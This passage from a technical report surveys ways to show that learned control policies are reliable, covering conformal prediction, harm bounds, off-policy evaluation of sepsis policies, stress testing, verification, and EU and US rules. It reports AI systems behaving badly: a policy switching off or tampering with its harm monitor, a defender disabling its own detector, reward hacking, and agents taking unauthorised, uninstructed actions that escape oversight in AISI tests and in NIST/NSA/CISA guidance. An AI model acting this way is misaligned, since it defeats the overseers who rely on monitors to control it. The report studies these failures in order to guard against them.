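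Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The severity of this tradeoff depends heavily on the task. Pan and colleagues' detector for reward hacking worked well on a traffic task but failed on a COVID-19 task.

The underlying assumption is that dangerous cases look unfamiliar. It fails for the quiet intruder, whose alerts look just like a clean server's. An attack can also lower a network's uncertainty, as it did for most of the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues tested.

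Referral also assumes that the person will do better than the policy. The OpenAI staff who let the earlier ExploitGym run continue were probably at least as competent as the people most organisations would have on call.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate for any model's predictions, however poor the model. Suppose a system predicts how long each recovery from an intrusion will take. The engineers collect 99 past recoveries that the system didn't train on and record how much longer than predicted each one took. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors, say three hours, and add it to every future prediction. The next recovery then has at least a 95% chance of finishing within the extended time.

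If the new recovery comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it ranks above the 95th smallest at most five times in a hundred. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases wouldn't change their joint probability. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, and it doesn't require the model to be right.

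A new kind of attack is not exchangeable with old ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If an attacker chooses intrusions that take unusually long to clean up, every predicted cleanup time could be too short.

The guarantee can mislead even when it holds, because it is an average over all cases. Suppose 95% of recoveries follow routine infections, and the extended time is enough for 99% of those. The other 5% follow serious attacks, and the extended time is enough for only 20% of those. Overall coverage is still 95%. Engineers can calibrate the prediction separately for serious attacks, but they may have only a handful of examples.

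Guaranteeing a small error rate also takes a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of α, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 past cases, so 19 are enough for 5%, but the aviation target of one in a billion requires almost a billion. Some versions of the method adjust the margin after every miss, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target when conditions drift, but the miss that prompts an adjustment may already have caused damage.

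### Bounding harm with plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not require knowing the true model. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that expert. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, the true probability cannot be higher.

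In their formal version, each member is a theory with a probability, which Bayes' rule updates. If each observation is an independent draw from the same process, the safeguard can use the single theory with the largest value of:

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

After enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

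A policy that changes as it learns doesn't produce independent data, so Bengio and colleagues give a second bound. It keeps a set of plausible theories. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The safeguard takes the highest estimate of harm in the set and blocks the action if that exceeds a limit. If the designers choose α so that

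α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set forever and the bound always holds. (This δ is a probability of failure, unlike the δ that measures the size of an ambiguity set.) A shrinking ambiguity set gives no such assurance over a long run.

The quiet intruder is a good test of the idea. The defender has three theories: a clean server, an ordinary intruder (prior 0.04) and a quiet one (prior 0.01). After hours of silence, the risk from waiting is about 1% under an ordinary Bayesian average, and nearly all of it comes from the quiet intruder. This is below the 5% limit, so the defender is allowed to wait.

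For a 95% guarantee against a threat whose prior is 0.01, α must be below 0.0005. The set then includes the quiet-intruder theory, under which waiting is certain to leave the server compromised, so the safeguard blocks waiting. The defender restores the server once, at a loss of 5, and removes any intruder. This is more cautious than the averages justify, since the expected loss from a quiet intruder over an eight-hour night is only 1.6. But it removes an intruder that a defender using ordinary updating would have left in place.

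If α were 0.05 instead, the quiet-intruder theory would drop out of the set and the bound on harm would fall to zero. To choose α, the designers need to know the prior probability of the true theory, but they don't know which theory is true. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no α works. None of the three theories includes an attacker who has corrupted the clean copy, so after a restoration all three predict that the server is safe.

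Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguards on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode, so seeking high payouts conflicted with safety. They ran each version for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls.

With a small α, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but very little reward, even when the limit on acceptable harm was fairly generous. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, its results were much like those of the ordinary Bayesian average. All 1,024 theories began with the same probability, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. The guarantee holds at values that small, but in this experiment the safeguard then blocks almost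 every action and leaves the agent nearly useless.

The averages also hid a dangerous error. For large values of α, the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion. It overestimated the risk of most actions, but mainly the less dangerous ones, for which overestimates were least useful.

Explosions were still common even with a version of the safeguard that used the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. An operator who wants less than a 1% chance of disaster in a year of hourly decisions needs a limit of about one in a million per decision. Very few theories about computer networks are accurate enough to support a limit that low.

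A further difficulty arises if the policy can tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict harm itself, and another might predict what the monitoring system records as harm. While the monitor works, the two make identical predictions, so evidence can't separate them. If the policy switches the monitor off, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm, so that the safeguard can try to block the first attempt, while both theories are still in the set. That would have dealt with the defender that disabled its detector to avoid alerts, if someone had anticipated tampering.

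Much of the practical work remains. Calculating the probabilities for a realistic set of theories is far too slow, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The policy might then learn to propose actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### Do several safeguards add up?

Operators can combine several of these methods. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. But if a shield, a backup controller and an unfamiliarity detector all get their information from the same intrusion detector, an attacker who evades that detector defeats all three, and the combined miss rate may be no better than one in ten.

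It therefore makes sense to choose safeguards that depend on different things, even if one of them is crude. Restoring the server once a day, regardless of alerts, adds about 0.21 to the hourly cost. It limits an undetected intruder to a day and doesn't require a detector, a prior or an estimate of how attackers behave. It does require a clean copy, which engineers can check against a second copy kept offline, out of reach of intruders on the network.

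## How can reliability be shown before and during use?

Engineers usually test a learned policy by running it many times and counting its failures, because they have no reference to compare it with, as they do when they check one clean copy of a server against another. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a policy that rarely fails can pass a long test by luck.

### How much a clean record proves

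If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by 10,000 aircraft.

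According to a Princeton filing described in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. Showing this for a single kind of task would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A defender that runs for 30,000 hours on a network with only three intrusions has had three chances to miss one, so the record is weak evidence of its miss rate. Choosing the best of several policies also weakens the result. If engineers test ten policies that each fail once in 1,000 trials, each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 40%.

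Distribution shift weakens the bound on the failure rate more than either problem does. Suppose 1% of the situations in use are of a kind that the test never included. The policy might fail in all of them, so the bound after 30,000 trials without a failure rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. Another million trials of the old kind would hardly change it. Attackers also choose situations rather than drawing them at random, so if the policy fails in any reachable situation, they can try to produce that situation every time, as KataGo's opponents did.

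### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

A hospital can't run 30,000 trials of an untested treatment policy on patients, but it can use records of doctors' decisions to estimate how the policy would have performed. This method, called off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.

Let β(a | s) be the probability that doctors choose action a for a patient in state s. Each patient's weight w multiplies one ratio for every decision, and the estimate is a weighted average of the returns G:

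w = product over decisions of π(a | s) / β(a | s)

estimated value = Σ wG / Σ w, summed over patients

Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and the new policy always gives B. Patients who received A get a weight of zero, and those who received B get a weight of 10. Of 1,000 patients, 100 count towards the estimate. If each patient's treatment involves three such decisions in a row, only one of the 1,000 counts.

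A long stay in intensive care involves many more decisions. The table shows how many of 3,417 test patients would have treatment that matched a policy at every one of 18 decisions, if each decision had the same chance of a match.

| Chance that doctors match the policy at each decision | Expected patients who match all 18 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1,357 |
| 90% | 513 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 50% | 0.01 |

Designers can keep more patients in the calculation by letting the evaluated policy occasionally choose other actions, so that a mismatch lowers a patient's weight without making it zero. A few large weights can still dominate. The effective sample size measures this:

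effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the others have 0.1 each, the effective sample size is about 4. That patient supplies half the total weight. On a scale where survival scores 100 and death −100, the estimate would be 100 points higher if that patient lived than if they died.

More records reduce this kind of error, but not error caused by missing information. For example, doctors may give a drug to patients who look worse in ways that nobody recorded. The drug will then appear more harmful than it is, however many patients the database contains.

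### The AI Clinician

The best-known test case is treating sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to use and when.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to build the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, split it into four-hour periods, and used 48 variables to sort each period into one of 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient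 was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

The researchers built 500 models and chose the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. On the 128 hospitals, off-policy evaluation gave this policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

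If we ignore discounting, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. An improvement that large should have made readers suspicious, since Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths. They did say the system needed prospective trials.

They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, but this doesn't show that matching helped. Doctors gave almost exactly the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, but they gave a vasopressor at all only 17% of the time. So at least 41 of those 58 percentage points come from periods when the patient received none, usually because they didn't need any.

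### Why doing nothing scored so well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models in the published results, a policy that never gave any drugs scored higher than the doctors.

For example, suppose half of all patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and survive 98% of the time. The other half are severely ill, always receive drugs, and survive 60% of the time. The doctors' policy scores 58. The no-drug policy scores 96 because only the mildly ill patients, whose treatment matches it, count towards its score, even though it might kill most of the severely ill.

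Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave essentially this explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The weighting bases the no-drug policy's score on the healthiest patients alone, so its high score is no reason to withhold treatment. The explanation is right, but the same method produced the AI Clinician's score. A policy could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die, because the method would then give those deaths very little weight.

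Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In one case, the patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and their version of the policy recommended no treatment. This is alarming, but it is limited evidence against the original system. They showed only one patient, and their policy differed from the AI Clinician's because they used sicker patients and one-hour periods.

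Their criticism of the four-hour periods applies directly to the original. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary would then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

Rare treatments cause another problem, which *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) credits Jeter and colleagues with identifying. Doctors' usual treatments for very ill patients have consistently poor results, while the estimates for unusual treatments are noisy and sometimes high. The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, with at most about 13 training examples each on average. Suppose ten rare treatments each have a true survival rate of 60%, and doctors have tried each one four times. There is a 75% chance that all four patients survived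 with at least one of the treatments, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick that treatment.

In guidelines published in 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, asked whether a system had access to everything the doctors considered, how many patients really counted in its evaluation, and whether it would behave as intended with new patients. Testing on an independent database can't settle all of these questions. Using data from 128 other hospitals guards against a policy that suited one hospital by luck, but doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, so the same bias can appear in both databases.

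### Later sepsis policies and a randomised trial

Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports no significant difference between the estimated values of the doctors' treatment and of no treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with doctors, along with estimates of quality and safety, because the researchers could not test the policy on live patients. Measuring agreement can reveal a reckless policy, but it can't show that a policy is better than the doctors, since one that copied them would score perfectly.

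The most prominent successor is OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. It addresses the narrower question of when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if the policy had guided the decision. In a group where 33% would otherwise die, that would reduce deaths to about 28.5%.

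Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, praise the study's external validation and range of sensitivity analyses, but they also identify several weaknesses:

- The reward was −20 for death and +1 for each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Enough small rewards could outweigh a death.
- The model used 14 variables describing the patient's current state, with no recent trends or treatment history. It also lacked information on antibiotics.
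- An unrecorded factor linked to both vasopressin use and the outcome, by at least 46% each, could explain the whole benefit.
- The simple rules used for comparison started vasopressin later than current guidelines and evidence suggest, which made them easy to beat.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for rewarding only survival and ignoring blood pressure. OVISS was later criticised for including short-term rewards. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but an evaluation that uses the training reward can't show which is better for patients, so evaluations should report deaths separately from the reward.

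Other evidence on early vasopressin is less encouraging. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a July 2026 analysis, found no significant difference in mortality from adding vasopressin early. It used two databases that had also been used to validate OVISS, and a doubly robust method, which combines a model of patients' outcomes with a model of doctors' choices and can tolerate an error in one of them.

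The randomised VASSPR trial then tested early vasopressin directly. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, it assigned whole hospitals to strategies that recommended starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors could depart from the strategy when they thought it best. The lower threshold did not reduce mortality among the 3,959 patients, according to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026). These results can be compared with the doses in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review.

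| | Earlier vasopressin | Later vasopressin |
|---|---|---|
| OVISS: median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.20 (policy) | 0.37 (doctors) |
| VASSPR: median dose of other vasopressors before the start | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| VASSPR: deaths within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

The difference in deaths was 1.2 percentage points, well below the 4.5 points that OVISS would suggest. If the two groups were about equal in size and we treat patients as individually randomised, the data are compatible with anything from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2 more. The range is probably wider than that, because whole hospitals were assigned to each group.

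VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, while the learned policy would choose a time for each patient, and the benefit might depend on choosing the right patients. VASSPR therefore doesn't refute OVISS, but it removes the simplest reason to expect the projected benefit, which was that doctors generally start vasopressin too late. Only a trial that randomly assigns doctors or hospitals to use the policy could show whether individual timing saves lives.

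Such a trial would measure the doctors' response as well as the policy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical care doctors chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the advice. It also tracks choices next to the recommended dose and further away. An estimate leaves out these effects if it assumes doctors either obey the policy or ignore it.

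### Searching for likely failures

Where engineers have a simulator, they can look for failures instead of waiting for them. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2015, treats this as a reinforcement learning problem. The tester's actions are disturbances x, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and the aim is to find the most probable sequence that makes the policy fail:

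maximise Σ log P(x | s), summed over time steps, among runs that end in failure

Suppose a drone doesn't correct for sideways gusts, and hits a wall if four gusts push it a total of 4 metres. Each push independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Ignoring constants, the log-likelihood is −8 for one 4-metre gust and three calm steps, and −2 for four 1-metre gusts. The four moderate gusts are therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so a tester who tried only single strong gusts would miss the more likely cause of a crash.

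Engineers can also use a search to measure the failure rate. Suppose a policy fails only from unusual starting positions, which occur in 1% of runs, and it fails in 1% of the runs that start there. Ordinary testing would find about one failure in 10,000 runs. If the tester starts half the runs from the unusual positions, 10,000 runs produce about 50 failures. Each is counted as 0.02 of a failure because the test made those positions 50 times as common. The estimated failure rate is still one in 10,000, but it is much more precise because it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

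Testers need to know which conditions are likely to make a policy fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of a policy, which failed more often, and used it to choose difficult starting conditions for the final version. This works if the final version fails under similar conditions. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may direct testing away from it.

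A failure found this way is useful even if the probabilities are rough, because engineers can replay it and repair the policy. But the probabilities apply only to accidents. An attacker can choose a sequence precisely because the designers thought it too unlikely to matter.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can rule out a specified failure for every input in a range, including untested inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, which cut memory use to a few megabytes but made the system's behaviour harder to inspect.

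Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five options, from no manoeuvre to a strong turn left or right. Each of its 300 hidden units computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so the unit either outputs zero or behaves linearly.

A tiny network shows why this helps. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be:

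y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Each term can reach 0.5, so adding these limits gives only y ≤ 1. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0.5, the second term is zero, so y is at most 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the first term is zero, so y is again at most 0.5. The property therefore holds for all infinitely many values of x.

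A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an algorithm that works with linear constraints and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. They used it to prove that one of the ACAS Xu networks advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property limited the advice after a weak left turn when the aircraft were far apart vertically, and for this one the algorithm found an input that broke the rule. Such a counterexample is as useful as a proof because it shows engineers what to fix.

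Each proof covers a single advisory. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also have to model how the aircraft respond, how accurate the sensors are and how successive advisories interact. Engineers must also define terms such as "near" and "approaching from the left" numerically. Verification tools often treat arithmetic as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results, so a property proved with almost no margin may fail in practice.

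ACAS Xu suits this method because it has few inputs and engineers can state what each advisory should do. A sepsis policy may be just as small, but nobody can write down the correct dose for every state. For a camera-based driving policy, even the set of images that contain a pedestrian has no simple formula.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

When reliability cannot be proved, the most informative test is an adaptive attack, which targets the defence as well as the policy. Many designers have tried to test their own defences this way and missed weaknesses. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

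Some simple checks can expose a weak attack. An attack with no limit on its size should always succeed. If it doesn't, it is probably broken, as in the tests that Feng and colleagues corrected, where the attack's gradients had vanished. A repeated attack should do at least as much damage as its first step, and random changes should not do more damage than calculated ones.

Testers should report how much effort they put into their attacks, because "no attack succeeded" could describe an afternoon of testing or the thousands of processor hours that Andam and colleagues used. They should also start a new attack after each repair, as the researchers did with KataGo. It helps if the testers have no stake in the result, since a designer has little reason to keep looking after several attacks have failed.

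### When the policy keeps learning

A test or proof applies to the version of a policy that engineers examined. If a hybrid system updates its belief, model or network during use, the result applies to the updated system only if the test or proof also covered those updates.

Engineers can sometimes arrange this by limiting what may change. For example, an attacker might use harmless traffic to teach the server's defender to ignore alerts. To prevent this, engineers could keep the defender's estimate of the false-alarm rate between 0.05 and 0.12. The defender's belief after an alert is lowest when the estimate is 0.12, and even then it is 0.26, above the restoration threshold of 0.25. This one calculation proves that an alert always leads to a restoration, whatever the defender learns.

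The limit also prevents useful learning. If a detector update really raises the false-alarm rate to 0.3, the defender keeps restoring the server needlessly. A wider limit would let the defender adapt, but the proof would no longer hold. A runtime safeguard outside the policy avoids part of this conflict, because its guarantee need not depend on what the policy has learned.

When a new version falls outside the tested limits, engineers need to test it again. The more updates they test, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose a team releases an update every week and wants no more than a 5% chance in a year of accepting one with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. Each update then needs about 69,500 trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed for a single update, which adds up to about 3.6 million trials a year.

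Operators can also watch for failures during use, but rare ones take time to show up. Suppose a policy makes 100 decisions a day, and a change in conditions raises its failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. An alarm that goes off after two failures within 20 days would have a 2% chance of going off in a 20-day period at the old rate, and a 41% chance of staying silent in one at the new rate. Some failures also take longer to detect. If a sepsis policy is judged by 90-day survival, operators would wait three months for the evidence. A network defender's failure may be an intruder nobody has noticed, which operators can't count.

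In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring of deployed AI systems as an immature field that is still developing best practices, validated methods and even common terms.

An operator can introduce a policy in stages. At first the policy only recommends actions while people decide, and later it gains authority over low-risk actions. The first stage reveals strange recommendations at little risk. It can't show what would have followed from recommendations that nobody carried out, so the operator still needs off-policy evaluation to estimate those outcomes.

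In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. They recommended setting thresholds for capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions a system may make. Their interviews also produced the requirements that operators be able to redirect or stop a running system, and that its logs let others review its decisions even when it acts too fast for people to follow.

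### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Article 9 also requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which at least stops them from choosing the measure after seeing the results.

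Several parts of Article 15 match failures of learned policies closely:

- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the permitted means.
- Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops.
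- Security measures must, where appropriate, deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

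Article 15 applies to only some of the systems discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A policy used only to defend a network may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. Aircraft fall largely under separate aviation law.

For systems that keep learning, the Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the original assessment. US law takes a similar approach to medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission, but significant changes outside it need further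 review. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

This suits a policy that its manufacturer retrains every few months better than one that changes after every patient. It also makes the acceptance test very important. If the plan for a sepsis policy accepted any update with a higher off-policy value, an update could pass by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients, for the same reason that giving no drugs scored so well. A better plan would also require a minimum effective sample size and separate results for the most severely ill.

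Newer US guidance concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, a usage that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes to an executive order on official language.

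The practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face appears to fit this definition. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by an adversary's injected instructions do not count as uninstructed. If an agent defending a network wiped a healthy server, investigators would therefore have to find out whether an intruder's text had prompted it before classifying the event.

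NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway, have people and AI systems attack the monitors, and start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

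Organisations following the practices would also share near misses, which could provide evidence about failures too rare to count directly. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an example from July, when agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a rate between about 4% and 15%. According to the article, this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

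One recovery practice is to replay the incident and check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. This tests only the route the agents took last time, so operators would also need to let a new attacker, or the agents themselves in an isolated copy of the system, look for another route.
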